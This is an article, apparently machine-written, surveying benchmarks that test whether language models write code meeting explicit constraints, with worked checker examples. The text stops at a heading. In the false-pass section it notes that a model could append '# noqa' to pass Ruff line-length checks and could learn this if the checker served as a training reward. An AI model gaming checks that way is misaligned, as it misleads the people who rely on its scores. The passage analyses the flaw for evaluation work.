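# Benchmarks for code generation under explicit constraints

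## What these benchmarks test and where they came from

Benchmarks for code generation under explicit constraints test whether a language model can write a working program that also meets stated requirements on the code. A requirement might specify a naming style or a library, ban a language feature, or limit the number of branches in a function. Most of these benchmarks date from 2025 and 2026. The early ones cover single functions and short programs, and several later ones cover coding agents, which are models that read files, run commands and edit a whole repository over many steps.

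A small task shows why the two measurements differ. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, use it as an illustration, though it is not an item in their benchmark. The model must write a function `fib(n)` that returns the n-th Fibonacci number, and it must use a for loop. Here are two possible answers:

```python
def fib(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
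```

```python
def fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

Both functions return 55 for `fib(10)`, and they agree for every other non-negative integer, so both pass a test that checks only outputs. But the recursive function breaks the instruction because it contains no for loop.

### Tests, checkers and judges

The for loop in this example is a constraint, which is an explicit requirement on the code beyond what the task asks the program to compute. Functional correctness means the program does what the task asks. Evaluators usually check this with unit tests, short pieces of code that run the program on a known input and compare the result with the expected answer, as in `fib(10) == 55`. Compliance means the code satisfies the stated constraints, and evaluators have to judge it separately.

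Where possible, that verdict comes from a checker, a program that returns pass or fail for one constraint. For the Fibonacci task, a crude checker could search the answer for the word "for", but a comment containing that word would also match. A better one converts the code into a syntax tree, a nested representation of its statements and expressions, and looks for a loop inside the function. Many checkers rely on a linter, a tool that scans source code without running it and flags style violations or likely mistakes. Zhong and colleagues started from Ruff, a Python linter with more than 800 rules, including limits on line length and on branches per function.

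Programs can't reliably check some constraints. For example, one constraint in *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) requires a comment on each function that clearly explains its purpose and logic. A program can find the comments but can't reliably tell whether they are clear. For such constraints, evaluators use a judge, a second language model that reads the code and decides whether it satisfies the constraint. *CIFE* uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge for everything, including functional correctness.

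The line between the task and its constraints is less sharp than the Fibonacci example suggests. Gunnu and colleagues count requirements on both how code behaves and how it looks as constraints. One of their examples requires excluding any combination that contains the number 7, and another requires rounding the final output to two decimal places. A program that ignores either requirement gives wrong answers, which an ordinary unit test could catch, so compliance in CIFE partly overlaps with functional correctness. The constraints in SWE-IF are closer to the narrow sense of the word. They cover style, code patterns, documentation, error handling and library use, and Zhong and colleagues describe them as non-functional.

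### Code benchmarks: run the program and see

These benchmarks combine two older lines of work. The code line starts with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each problem gives the model a function signature and a short description, and there are 7.7 unit tests per problem on average. Before then, evaluators mostly compared a model's code with a reference solution, using text-overlap scores such as BLEU. Chen and colleagues showed that BLEU is unreliable for this purpose, because programs certain to disagree with the reference on some input often scored higher than programs equivalent to it. They also noted that human developers judge code by whether it passes tests.

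A model that samples its output can write a different program on every attempt, so Chen and colleagues scored models with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the unit tests. To estimate it, they generated n programs per problem, counted the c programs that passed, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

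The fraction is the share of all possible draws of k programs that contain only failures. Subtracting it from one gives the chance of at least one success, and the score is the average of this chance over all problems. If a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 pass, pass@1 is 3/10, or 0.30, and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)² gives 0.51, and Chen and colleagues show that this kind of estimate is biased. They used n = 200 and values of k up to 100. The constraint benchmarks that run unit tests mostly report pass@1.

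Later code benchmarks use different problems but still grade programs by running tests. BigCodeBench has tasks that draw on several software libraries, LiveCodeBench has contest problems, and SWE-bench has real issues from GitHub repositories that the model must fix with a patch. All of them treat any two programs that pass the tests as equally good, which is the advantage of testing over comparison with a reference solution. For the same reason, a program that uses recursion when the user asked for a loop gets full credit if it passes.

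### Instruction-following benchmarks: constraints on prose

The other line began with ordinary text. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify. Typical instructions set a minimum word count, forbid commas or require the whole answer in JSON, a structured data format. All 25 types concern the text of the response rather than the content of a program.

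Even these simple checks sometimes give the wrong result. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with a certain phrase and the model puts the phrase in bold, a plain text comparison fails the answer because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser score, which also accepts an answer if it passes after such marks or its first or last line are removed. They warn that this score misses some real violations, because an answer that exceeds a word limit may pass once a line is removed. Several code benchmarks adopted the central idea of choosing requirements that a deterministic program can verify.

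FollowBench, which Jiang and colleagues released in the same year, has five levels of difficulty. Each level adds one constraint to the instruction from the previous level, so an evaluator can see how many levels a model passes before it fails. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024), a paper on training models to follow instructions, used FollowBench alongside IFEval because FollowBench has open-ended instructions that simple programs cannot check and that need a strong model such as GPT-4 as judge.

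FollowBench is at most loosely related to programming, so its scores are weak evidence about code. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced the MultiCodeIF benchmark, lists it with 820 tasks and places it outside the code domain. Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) class it as natural-language generation in *ANCHOR*. MultiCodeIF does carry over FollowBench's stepwise design, though. It starts from programming tasks with a single constraint and rewrites some of them into harder versions, adding exactly one constraint each time.

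### The suites

The most direct way to combine the two lines of work is to put a programming task and a list of constraints into one prompt. *CodeIF* (Yan, Guo et al., 2025) does this in four programming languages, with an average of 12.9 constraints per task, and uses GPT-4 as the judge. Its four metrics all count satisfied constraints, so a high score does not show that the code runs correctly. *IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) has two separate check functions for every problem, one for functional correctness and one for compliance with the constraints. Each problem is available in English and Chinese.

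Developers often state a requirement only after they have seen some code, and three suites reproduce this. *CodeIF-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds requirements over successive turns and verifies each with its own tests. SWE-IF (Zhong and colleagues, first released as Vibe Checker) presents its five constraints either all at once or one per turn. *CodeAlignBench* (Mehralian, Shar and colleagues, 2025) takes its constraints from a study in which 30 developers compared pairs of correct programs and wrote down how to improve the one they liked less. It gives models each instruction either with the original problem or as a follow-up to existing code.

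CodeIF and CodeIF-Bench have similar names but are different benchmarks from different teams. The reference list in CodeAlignBench mistakenly gives the CodeIF-Bench paper for both.

*PACIFIC* (Dreyfuss, Abu Nassar and colleagues, 2025) differs from the other suites in that the model under test writes no program. Instead, it receives a starting value and a chain of small operations, and must work out the result without running any code. One operation moves to the next perfect square, so 4 becomes 9. Another shifts every letter back by one, so IBM becomes HAL. A generator produces new test sets on demand. Because the benchmark tests whether a model can carry out instructions in sequence and trace code, rather than write code to a specification, comparisons with results from the other suites should take that difference into account.

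Four suites from 2026 test coding agents, and their constraints can apply to how the agent works as well as to the code it writes. For example, a developer may want the agent to reproduce a bug before fixing it. An evaluator can't tell from the finished patch whether the agent did this, so they need a record of its actions.

- Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OctoBench*, test agents under three harnesses. A harness is the software around an agent that supplies its system prompt, tools and reminders, and many of the constraints come from the harness itself.
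- Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, spread their rules over five places where an agent finds instructions, such as tool descriptions, project files and the user's messages.
- Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MTAC-IFBench*, have agents build up a software project over about seven turns, while the user adds constraints and revises old ones.
- ANCHOR uses tasks from real GitHub issues. Some of its constraints come with an explicit order or priority.

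The table compares the twelve suites. In the last column, "single-turn" means all constraints arrive in one prompt, and "multi-turn" means they arrive over the course of a conversation.

| Suite | Date | Tasks | Languages or project types | Constraints per task | Compliance check | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIF, Yan and colleagues | 2025 | 1,200 | Java, Python, Go, C++ | 12.9 on average | Judge | Single-turn |
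| CodeIF-Bench, Wang and colleagues | March 2025 | 122 | Python | Pool of 7 or 9 types, added one at a time | Unit tests | Single- and multi-turn |
| MultiCodeIF, *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* | 2025 | 2,021 | 14 languages | 1 in 1,526 tasks, several in 495 | Checkers for 16 constraint types, judge for 11 | Single-turn, plus rounds of feedback |
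| IFEvalCode, Yang and colleagues | July 2025 | 810, each in two human languages | Python, Java, C++, C#, TypeScript, JavaScript, PHP, Shell | 3 or 5 on average (the paper gives both) | Checkers | Single-turn |
| CodeAlignBench, Mehralian and colleagues | October 2025 | No total given | Python, Java, JavaScript | 1 | Checkers and judge | Single-turn, or one follow-up |
| CIFE, Gunnu and colleagues | December 2025 | 1,000 | Python | 7 on average | Judge | Single-turn |
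| PACIFIC, Dreyfuss and colleagues | December 2025 | Generator; 15 sets of 99 in the paper | Python, Java, C++ | 3 to 15 operations | Comparison with the exact output | Single-turn in the paper |
| SWE-IF, Zhong and colleagues | 2026 | 1,140 and 1,055 | Python | 5 | Checkers | Single- and multi-turn |
| OctoBench, Ding and colleagues | January 2026 | 217 | Several languages | 32.7 checklist items on average | Three judges | Agent, mostly single-turn |
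| Harness-IF, Huang and colleagues | July 2026 | 60 | Several languages | 25 to 35 | Mostly judge, some checkers | Agent, multi-turn |
| MTAC-IFBench, Wen and colleagues | September 2026 | 100 | Front-end, tool, data-analysis, testing and algorithm projects | 91.33 on average | Checkers and judge agents | Agent, multi-turn |
| ANCHOR, Zhu and colleagues | 2026 | 358 | Python, Go, Java, TypeScript, Rust, C, C++, C# | About 8 | Checkers and judges | Agent, single-turn |

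The constraint counts are not directly comparable because the papers count different things. The 91.33 constraints in MTAC-IFBench are a total over a whole conversation. Each turn has 12.97, almost the same as a single CodeIF prompt. In Harness-IF, an agent receives 25 to 35 rules, but only 10 to 27 of them apply to a given task. In the single-turn version of CodeIF-Bench, a model gets just one added requirement at a time, however many are in the task's pool.

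The comparison tables in these papers are not always reliable. Wen and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both list CodeIF as using code or rules to judge outputs, but Yan and colleagues, who created it, relied mainly on GPT-4. The CodeIF-Bench paper reports 122 tasks and 879 added requirements, but two later papers list it with 124 tasks and the MultiCodeIF paper lists it with 879 tasks.

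## How constraints are chosen and attached to tasks

Most of these suites reuse programming tasks from older benchmarks, so the new work is finding constraints and deciding which tasks to attach them to. Some teams match a fixed list of constraints to existing tasks. Others collect developers' complaints about code, or have a language model invent requirements. These choices affect how natural the prompts are and how high models score.

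### Fixed lists of constraints

CodeIF has 50 constraint templates, 40 of which have blanks for details such as names or numbers. Yan and colleagues wrote the templates after studying widely used code repositories and two existing benchmarks, McEval and FullStackBench. The table paraphrases one template from each of the eight categories and gives each category's share of the benchmark's constraints.

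| Category | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Each function has at most N parameters | 22.8% |
| Variable | Variable names follow a given naming convention | 18.2% |
| Structural control | The code has no for loop | 14.2% |
| Combination | A named class implements a named interface | 13.5% |
| File | The code imports certain libraries | 9.8% |
| Function | The code calls no function from a given list | 7.9% |
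| Class | The code defines a class with a given name | 7.5% |
| Interface | The code defines an interface with a given name | 6.0% |

To attach constraints to a task, Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original question, a randomly generated list of constraint templates, and examples prepared by human experts. GPT-4 moved any restrictions on the code from the question to the list, filled in the templates' blanks to suit the question, and fixed contradictions. Yan and colleagues told it to modify constraints where it could and to delete only those that were contradictory or impossible. A constraint could therefore stay even if it had little to do with the task, as long as a model could satisfy it by writing some extra code. A language model then marked which constraints depend on others. For example, a class can have the required methods only if the code defines that class.

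VeriCode, the constraint list behind SWE-IF, is also a fixed list, but its contents come from rules that programmers already use. Zhong and colleagues started with the 800-plus rules in Ruff. A linter sees only code, so they added some constraints on the text around it, such as a request for an explanation in JSON after the program. Where rules overlapped they kept the broader one, and they dropped rules that matter only in niche situations. They then removed constraints that a current model found easy, and experts on the team reviewed the rest. Thirty constraints survived: nine on coding style, nine on logic, six on documentation, four on error handling and two on libraries. Here is one from each category:

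- No line is longer than a set number of characters, usually 79 or 88.
- Each function has at most a set number of branches, with two to four recommended.
- Docstrings, the descriptions at the top of Python functions, follow the Google, NumPy or PEP 257 format.
- The code uses the standard name `OSError` and none of its aliases.
- File operations use the `pathlib` library instead of `os`, `glob` or `open`.

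For each problem, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the 30 constraints and had Claude 4 Opus go through them once. The model kept a constraint if it was relevant to the problem and didn't contradict one it had already kept, so if two relevant constraints conflicted, it kept the one that came first in the shuffled list. Claude 4 Opus, or another model in the same role, also had to choose values, such as the line length, that were achievable but challenging. A simple program replaced invalid values with defaults. Zhong and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 2.47% of its values were invalid, compared with 0.96% for Claude 4 Opus.

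### Requests from developers

Wang and colleagues looked for constraints in code review, where developers read each other's code and ask for changes. They used an algorithm to select 500 review comments that covered the range of an existing dataset. GPT-4o turned each comment into a short, general strategy for making requests, leaving out details of the original code. Two software engineering experts then removed strategies that no test could verify and merged similar ones, leaving nine.

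Seven of the nine strategies apply to any function. They cover valid inputs and outputs, exception handling, edge cases, extra functionality, comments and type annotations, code complexity, and coding standards such as PEP 8, Python's style guide. The other two apply only to tasks from larger projects, and concern whether the new code uses the surrounding code and uses it correctly. The list isn't purely a summary of the review comments, because Wang and colleagues showed GPT-4o three sample strategies (edge cases, exception handling, and input-output conditions) to illustrate the format, and all three are among the final nine.

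GPT-4o then applied the strategies to 122 existing tasks and wrote a concrete requirement and a matching test each time. Fifty of the tasks are short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark, and 72 come from DevEval, which draws on real repositories. One requirement specifies when a function must raise a `ValueError` and what the error message must say. A small Qwen model raised the error in the right situation but with the wrong message. Two developers checked and corrected the requirements and tests. If every task had one requirement for each strategy that applies to it, there would be 958 requirements, but the finished benchmark has 879.

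Mehralian and colleagues asked developers to compare correct programs and suggest improvements. Seven language models had written the programs as solutions to programming-contest problems. Ten developers with 3 to 16 years of experience took part for each of Python, Java and JavaScript. The researchers gave them no criteria for choosing between two solutions and allowed them to answer that they had no preference. They also repeated five comparisons and excluded developers who contradicted themselves.

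To turn these free-text answers into a catalogue, three of the researchers sorted a sample into categories by hand, and a language model sorted the rest. The model also picked out instructions that were general enough to reuse. "Use more descriptive names" works for many programs, while "rename get_y to get_height to be informative" works for only one. After a final human check, the catalogue had 228 instructions. They fall into three types:

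- Cosmetic instructions leave the logic alone, such as a request for comments on the complex parts.
- Structural instructions change how the code is built, for instance by forbidding functions inside other functions.
- Semantic instructions concern the algorithm, performance or correctness, such as a request for binary search.

The paper's counts for these types don't match the total. They add up to 225 in its table and 235 in its text, which gives ten more structural instructions.

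CodeAlignBench attaches instructions to solutions, whereas the other suites attach constraints to problems. Mehralian and colleagues first collect answers from all the models under test, then run a separate check for each instruction category to see whether that category applies to a given answer. For example, "Avoid recursion" applies only if the answer is recursive.

### Requirements written by a model

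For CIFE, Gunnu and colleagues took 1,000 Python tasks from four sources. The largest are McEval-Instruct (373 tasks) and ShareGPT (265), a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and the others are BigCodeBench and DS-1000, a set of data-science problems. To find out what developers care about, they annotated a sample of tasks and used a language model to cluster the annotations into 13 categories. GPT-4o-mini then generated the constraints for each task in four stages.

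The paper's worked example is a small web service for managing a product inventory. The original request already specifies Flask, a Python web framework, and requires the program to handle product IDs that don't exist.

1. GPT-4o-mini chose the relevant categories. Gunnu and colleagues told it to include a category if there was any plausible reason to, and it selected nine of the 13.
2. It extracted four requirements that were already in the request, including the two above.
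3. It added seven of its own, such as JSON responses, suitable HTTP status codes, unit tests, comments, and input validation to prevent injection attacks. At this stage it also had to remove duplicates and contradictions.
4. It filtered the combined list for constraints that were relevant, objective and limited to one requirement. Human annotators also took part in this stage. Seven constraints remained, four of them new. The requests for unit tests and comments were among those dropped.

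Finally, Gunnu and colleagues had the constraints merged into the original request, so a model receives one continuous text. Human experts rated a sample of constraints on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.87 for being a single requirement, 4.92 for relevance and 4.82 for objectivity. Despite these high ratings, the worked example has flaws. The final text covers the missing-ID case twice, and the constraint on input validation combines two aims, preventing attacks and preserving data integrity.

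### New tasks built around constraints

The other two suites have new tasks. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* describes how MultiCodeIF builds tasks from constraints. Its taxonomy has nine categories and 27 types, and draws on an earlier list of 24 coding-style violations, FollowBench's five constraint types, and real prompts from ShareGPT. Some constraints are concrete, such as requiring a dictionary as a parameter, a list of at most 100 elements, or Java code for JDK 11. Others are much vaguer, such as requiring readable code or setting the task in an algorithm competition.

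The ConstraGen pipeline has seven steps. In the first, GPT-4-Turbo extracts programming concepts from more than 1,400 pieces of code from GitHub and Hugging Face. The second step builds a prompt from a piece of code, its concepts, some worked examples and one constraint sampled from a pool. In the third, GPT-4-Turbo writes a new task that includes the constraint. The fourth step removes near-duplicates, and in the fifth, people review the remaining tasks. The last two steps produce harder versions of the tasks, with up to four constraints.

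Yang and colleagues had six computer science graduates write the IFEvalCode questions, starting from code and documentation on websites. The constraints cover features such as naming, the number of lines, the algorithm and its time complexity, and they differ between programming languages. The annotators translated the English questions into Chinese. The paper's text gives an average of three constraints per question, but its table gives an average of five, with a range from 2 to 15. The text also gives an average length of 100 tokens, while the table gives 340 for the English version. The table lists 810 problems in total, but its counts for the eight programming languages add up to 805.

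### Which constraints are realistic

CodeAlignBench has the most direct evidence that developers would make these requests, since developers wrote them. However, they were responding to contest solutions written by language models, and were asked for an instruction they might not have given in ordinary work. Wang and colleagues started from comments that reviewers made without being asked, but then used GPT-4o to apply every suitable strategy to every task, whether or not a reviewer would have raised it. VeriCode's rules are in real use, although that doesn't show that a user would put five of them in a prompt.

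The same constraint can be sensible for one task and odd for another. Gunnu and colleagues' prompt for rating CIFE's constraints uses "Avoid using global variables" as an example of an off-topic constraint that deserves the lowest relevance score, but the same rule is among CodeIF's 50 templates and in CodeAlignBench's catalogue of developer requests. Matching constraints to tasks therefore matters as much as the list of constraints. CodeIF is the weakest at this step because it starts with random templates and discourages GPT-4 from deleting any.

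Realistic constraints can also be hard to check. Wang et al. and Zhong et al. kept only constraints that a program can verify, which excludes requests to make the code easier to understand, even if such requests are common. MultiCodeIF and CIFE can include vaguer requests because they also use a language model as a judge.

### Conflicts, overlaps and leakage

Two constraints conflict if no program can satisfy both. The risk is greatest in CodeIF, which has long lists of constraints and at least nine pairs of opposite templates, such as "use a for loop" and "do not use a for loop". If GPT-4 missed a contradiction, even a perfect model would fail that task on any score that requires full compliance. CodeAlignBench avoids the problem by giving one instruction at a time, so its catalogue can include requests both to add comments and to remove unnecessary ones. MultiCodeIF limits its multi-constraint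 tasks to three categories, partly because many combinations of constraints gave tasks that were incoherent or couldn't be verified.

A constraint can also conflict with the task. For instance, CodeAlignBench's catalogue includes "Use greedy algorithm", which means making the best-looking choice at each step. For some problems, no greedy algorithm gives the right answer, so a model could comply only by writing incorrect code. The benchmark depends on its applicability check to keep this constraint from being attached to such problems.

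Overlapping constraints cause a different problem, because one mistake can count several times. If a CodeIF answer lacks a required class, it also fails any constraint on that class's methods or properties. CodeIF does record these dependencies. In CIFE's inventory example, one constraint asks the program to handle missing products and another asks for suitable status codes, including 404 for "not found". A program that returns 404 for a missing product largely satisfies both.

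MultiCodeIF removes repeated tasks using ROUGE-L, a similarity measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It discards a new task if its similarity to an earlier one is above 0.7. This catches near-copies but can miss duplicates that are worded differently.

Leakage means that a model was trained on the benchmark's material. Several suites are exposed to it because their base tasks have been public for years. A model that has memorized the published solution to an MBPP exercise can pass the original tests, but that solution wasn't written to satisfy the new constraint. Leakage could therefore raise functional correctness more than compliance and make the gap between them look larger than it is.

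The suites offer some protection against leaks. CodeAlignBench uses problems from LiveBench, which adds new ones regularly. Zhong and colleagues can change the numbers in VeriCode's constraints to produce hundreds of variants, and the MultiCodeIF team can run ConstraGen on new code. But these methods help only if someone keeps producing new versions, because any published set of tasks can leak. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk for CodeIF-Bench and say they will update the data.

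### Selecting for difficulty

Several teams chose questions or constraints that models handled poorly. Yang and colleagues told their annotators to write questions that would challenge existing models, then dropped every question that half of a group of models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7, could answer correctly. Zhong and colleagues tested each candidate constraint with Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks. They removed a constraint if the model followed it more than 90% of the time and the model's pass@1 didn't fall, and they reviewed borderline cases manually. The MultiCodeIF team built its multi-constraint tasks from three categories it calls challenging: interface specification, data structure and code quality. These had the lowest average scores in its single-constraint test, at 46.8%, 49.3% and 33.0%.

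Filtering out constraints that every model satisfies makes sense because they can't help rank the models. But the filter also lowers scores. Suppose a model gets 90% of 600 easy questions right and 20% of 400 hard ones. It scores 62% on the full set. Dropping the easy questions lowers its score to 20%, although the model hasn't changed.

IFEvalCode kept only questions that fewer than half of the screening models solved, so those models' average score on them has to be below 50%, no matter how well they do on ordinary requests. A second run could come out slightly higher, because some of the failures will have been bad luck. Yang and colleagues don't specify whether an answer also had to comply with the constraints to count as correct. On the English questions, the three named models wrote functionally correct code 33.6% to 38.5% of the time and complied with the constraints 20.5% to 22.6%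 of the time. These figures show that the questions are hard, but they are weak evidence about how often the same models would ignore a typical user's requirements.

VeriCode's filter is milder, but its effect grows when a task has several constraints. Zhong and colleagues note that even the best models satisfy a single constraint less than 90% of the time. This is partly because the filter removed constraints that one model followed more than 90% of the time, and constraints that are easy for one model are often easy for others. If a model satisfies each constraint independently with probability 0.85, it satisfies all five about 44% of the time. With probability 0.95, it does so about 77% of the time. A fairly small change in which constraints are kept can therefore change the headline score a lot.

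Using a single model as the filter may also put that model at a disadvantage, because the list keeps constraints the model handles badly and drops some it handles well. With five constraints in one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash satisfied all of them on 25.7% of the BigCodeBench tasks, the lowest rate among the seven leading models that Zhong and colleagues highlight. But it is smaller than some of the others, and Kimi K2 did worse on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude 4 Opus, which selected the constraints for each problem, had the highest rate on the BigCodeBench tasks, at 46.75%. Zhong and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro selected a similar mix of categories, so the choice of selector is less likely to explain this result.

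CodeAlignBench applies an instruction only to solutions that don't already follow it. For example, it applies "avoid recursion" only to solutions that use recursion, so models get no credit for solutions that avoided it from the start. This lowers scores compared with giving the instruction for every problem, but it resembles real use, since a developer has little reason to ask for a change that the code doesn't need.

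CodeIF's construction does not filter out what models already do well. Its 600 hard tasks differ from its 600 easy ones mainly in having more constraints, an average of 13.8 instead of 12.0. A 20% compliance score on CodeIF would therefore mean something different from a 20% score on IFEvalCode, even if both suites counted compliance the same way.

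## Checking compliance with tests, linters and syntax trees

Checkers take little compute and should always return the same result for the same code. But someone first has to turn a constraint written in English into a property that a program can test, and that property doesn't always match the constraint.

### Four kinds of checker

CodeIF-Bench uses tests that run the code. Suppose a constraint says that `root(n)` must raise a `ValueError` with the message "n is negative" when n is below zero. A test for it could look like this:

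```python
try:
    root(-1)
except ValueError as error:
    assert str(error) == "n is negative"
else:
    assert False
```

Without the last two lines, a function that never raises an error would pass. Because the comparison is exact, a function also fails if its message has an extra full stop, which is fair only if the constraint spells out the message.

Wang and colleagues' tests for comments have to read the source code, because calling a function doesn't reveal its comments. An answer must pass both the new tests and the task's original tests, so a failure can mean that the code violates the constraint, gives wrong results, or both.

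In IFEvalCode, Yang and colleagues check these two questions with separate functions. The function for constraints returns a single result for the whole problem, so an answer that satisfies four of five constraints gets the same score as one that satisfies none. One passage in the paper swaps the names of the two functions, which could mislead anyone who reuses them.

SWE-IF relies on a linter. Zhong and colleagues built 27 of their 30 checkers on Ruff, and wrote the rest with syntax trees or regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. To check that no function has more than two branches, they run roughly this command:

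```
ruff check - --select PLR0912 --config "lint.pylint.max-branches=2"
```

The dash makes Ruff read the model's code from standard input. The `--select` option restricts the check to rule PLR0912, which counts branches, and the last option sets the maximum number of branches. Changing the 2 to a 4 makes the constraint easier. Ruff exits with code 0 if it finds no violations. Any other outcome, including a syntax error or a crash, counts as a failure.

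Ruff handles only Python, but MultiCodeIF covers 14 programming languages, so *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* describes checkers built on tools such as Tree-sitter, a parser that produces syntax trees for many languages. A checker can search the tree for a pattern, such as a lambda expression in a Kotlin program or a call to a stack's `pop()` method. The prompt GPT-4-Turbo uses to write each task also includes the checking script, which should help keep the tasks checkable. Another tool, Guesslang, identifies which language a piece of code is in. The paper lists it under rule-based evaluation, although it is a trained classifier and can misidentify the language.

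### A checker for "no if statements"

Consider this task: write `positives(numbers)`, which returns the positive numbers in a list, and use no if statements. The following checker uses Python's own parser:

```python
import ast

def no_if_statements(code):
    tree = ast.parse(code)
    return not any(isinstance(node, ast.If) for node in ast.walk(tree))
```

`ast.parse` turns the code into a syntax tree, `ast.walk` visits every node, and `ast.If` is the node type for an if statement. If the checker finds such a node, it returns `False`, meaning that the answer fails. Here are four possible answers:

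```python
# Plain if
def positives(numbers):
    result = []
    for n in numbers:
        if n > 0:
            result.append(n)
    return result

# Conditional expression
def positives(numbers):
    result = []
    for n in numbers:
        result += [n] if n > 0 else []
    return result

# Filter inside a comprehension
def positives(numbers):
    return [n for n in numbers if n > 0]

# Dictionary lookup
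def positives(numbers):
    result = []
    for n in numbers:
        result += {True: [n], False: []}[n > 0]
    return result
```

All four return `[3, 5]` for `[3, -1, 5]`. In the plain version, the tree has an `If` node inside the `For` node, so the checker returns `False`. The parser turns the conditional expression into an `IfExp` node, which is a different type, so the checker returns `True`. The comprehension stores `n > 0` in its own list of filters and contains no `If` node, so it passes. The dictionary version contains only a comparison and a lookup, so it also passes.

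| Answer | Node that makes the choice | Checker for if statements | Checker for any use of `if` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain if | `If` | Fail | Fail |
| Conditional expression | `IfExp` | Pass | Fail |
| Filter inside a comprehension | `comprehension` | Pass | Fail |
| Dictionary lookup | `Subscript` | Pass | Pass |

The checker is right all four times by Python's grammar, because only the plain version contains an if *statement*. But a user who asked for no if statements might be annoyed to find the word `if` in the answer. The last column shows a broader checker that also rejects `IfExp` nodes and comprehension filters. It suits that user, but it rejects two answers that obey the literal wording. Another user might want no branching at all, perhaps as an exercise. Both checkers would then miss a violation in the dictionary lookup, which chooses between two results as an if statement does.

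Clearer wording removes most of this problem. SWE-IF's prompt for the branch limit lists what counts as a branch: `if`, `elif` and `else` statements, for loops, try-except clauses and match-case statements. Conditional expressions aren't on the list, so it's clear from the prompt that the limit doesn't cover them.

### False passes and false failures

A false pass is a pass for code that breaks the constraint, and a false failure is a failure for code that obeys it. Checkers for banned constructs can also give a correct pass that is weak evidence the model followed the rule. An empty file passes a limit on line length and a ban on if statements, and a program that never handles exceptions passes SWE-IF's rule on using `OSError` instead of its aliases. On the BigCodeBench tasks, the seven leading models passed the error-handling constraints 96% to 100% of the time. Zhong and colleagues take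 this as a sign that models reliably follow constraints with an explicit, local form in the code, but some of those passes could come from programs that contained nothing the rule applied to.

Code can also easily break a rule and still pass Ruff. Developers can silence a warning by ending the line with the comment `# noqa`, unless the user runs Ruff with the option `--ignore-noqa`. The helper function that Zhong and colleagues publish doesn't use this option, so a model could write an overlong line, append the comment and pass. This would matter more if someone used the checker as a reward in training, because a model could learn to add the comment.

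False failures can come from the functional tests too. SWE-IF's `pathlib` constraint, for example, rules out `open()`, but some unit tests replace `open()` with a stand-in to avoid needing a real file. A program that obeys the constraint bypasses the stand-in, looks for a real file and crashes. Zhong and colleagues warn about this in their notes on the constraint and advise against attaching it to code that uses `open()`. If it is attached to such code anyway, the benchmark records a fault in the test as a loss of functional correctness.

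The breadth of a rule also affects the score. For the docstring constraint, the checker applies all of Ruff's docstring rules, so one formatting error in one function fails the whole answer. The result can also depend on the version of Ruff, because a later release may add or change rules.

The papers give little evidence on how often the checkers are wrong. Two of the SWE-IF researchers reviewed 500 constraints attached to 100 tasks and judged all of them relevant and free of conflicts, but they did not review the checkers' results. Zhong and colleagues say that static analysis can make rare mistakes in complex cases, but they give no rate. For CodeIF-Bench, the two developers who corrected the tests also ran them. That should remove broken tests, although a test can run without errors and still be too strict or too lenient. Measuring the error rate would require labeling a sample of model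 answers by hand and comparing the labels with the checkers' output.

### The C# scores in IFEvalCode

The low C# scores in IFEvalCode look more like a checking problem than a weakness of the models. All the models that Yang and colleagues list complied with the constraints on 1.9% to 6.8% of the English C# questions and 0% to 6.8% of the Chinese versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied on 43% of the Shell questions and 34% of the JavaScript questions, but on only 3.9% of the C# questions.

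The percentages correspond to 103 C# questions and 105 Python questions, although the paper's table lists 100 and 103 respectively. These two corrections bring the total to the stated 810. On the English questions, the worst models therefore complied on two C# questions and the best on seven. Models with half a billion parameters were five questions behind some of the strongest models of early 2025.

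The C# scores for functional correctness are also odd. GPT-4o wrote correct code for 15.5% of the English questions, but the newer GPT-4.1 did so for only 1.0% and Grok 3 for none. Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 billion parameters reached 9.7%. GPT-4.1 beats that small model by a wide margin in every other language, so weak programming skill probably doesn't explain its C# score. One possible cause is that a model's code conflicts with the test code, for example if both define a `Main` method.

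Such a clash would explain the correctness scores better than the compliance scores, which are low even for models that did comparatively well on correctness. The C# constraints may be harder, or the check functions may test for something that the questions don't clearly request. Java and C++ also have low compliance, at 7.8% and 6.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the cause may not be specific to C#. Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on similar tasks, which raised its average compliance from 20.7% to 34.2% but its C# compliance only from 4.9% to 6.8%, a gain of two questions.

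Researchers could test the check functions directly by running them on C# answers written to clearly satisfy the constraints. If those answers fail, the functions are at fault. They could start with Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmark implementations hosted on a UK government site, which includes all 810 problems from Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Until someone settles the question, the C# scores are poor evidence about models. Leaving them out raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average compliance on the English questions from 22.6% to 25.3%.

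### Tasks with an exact answer

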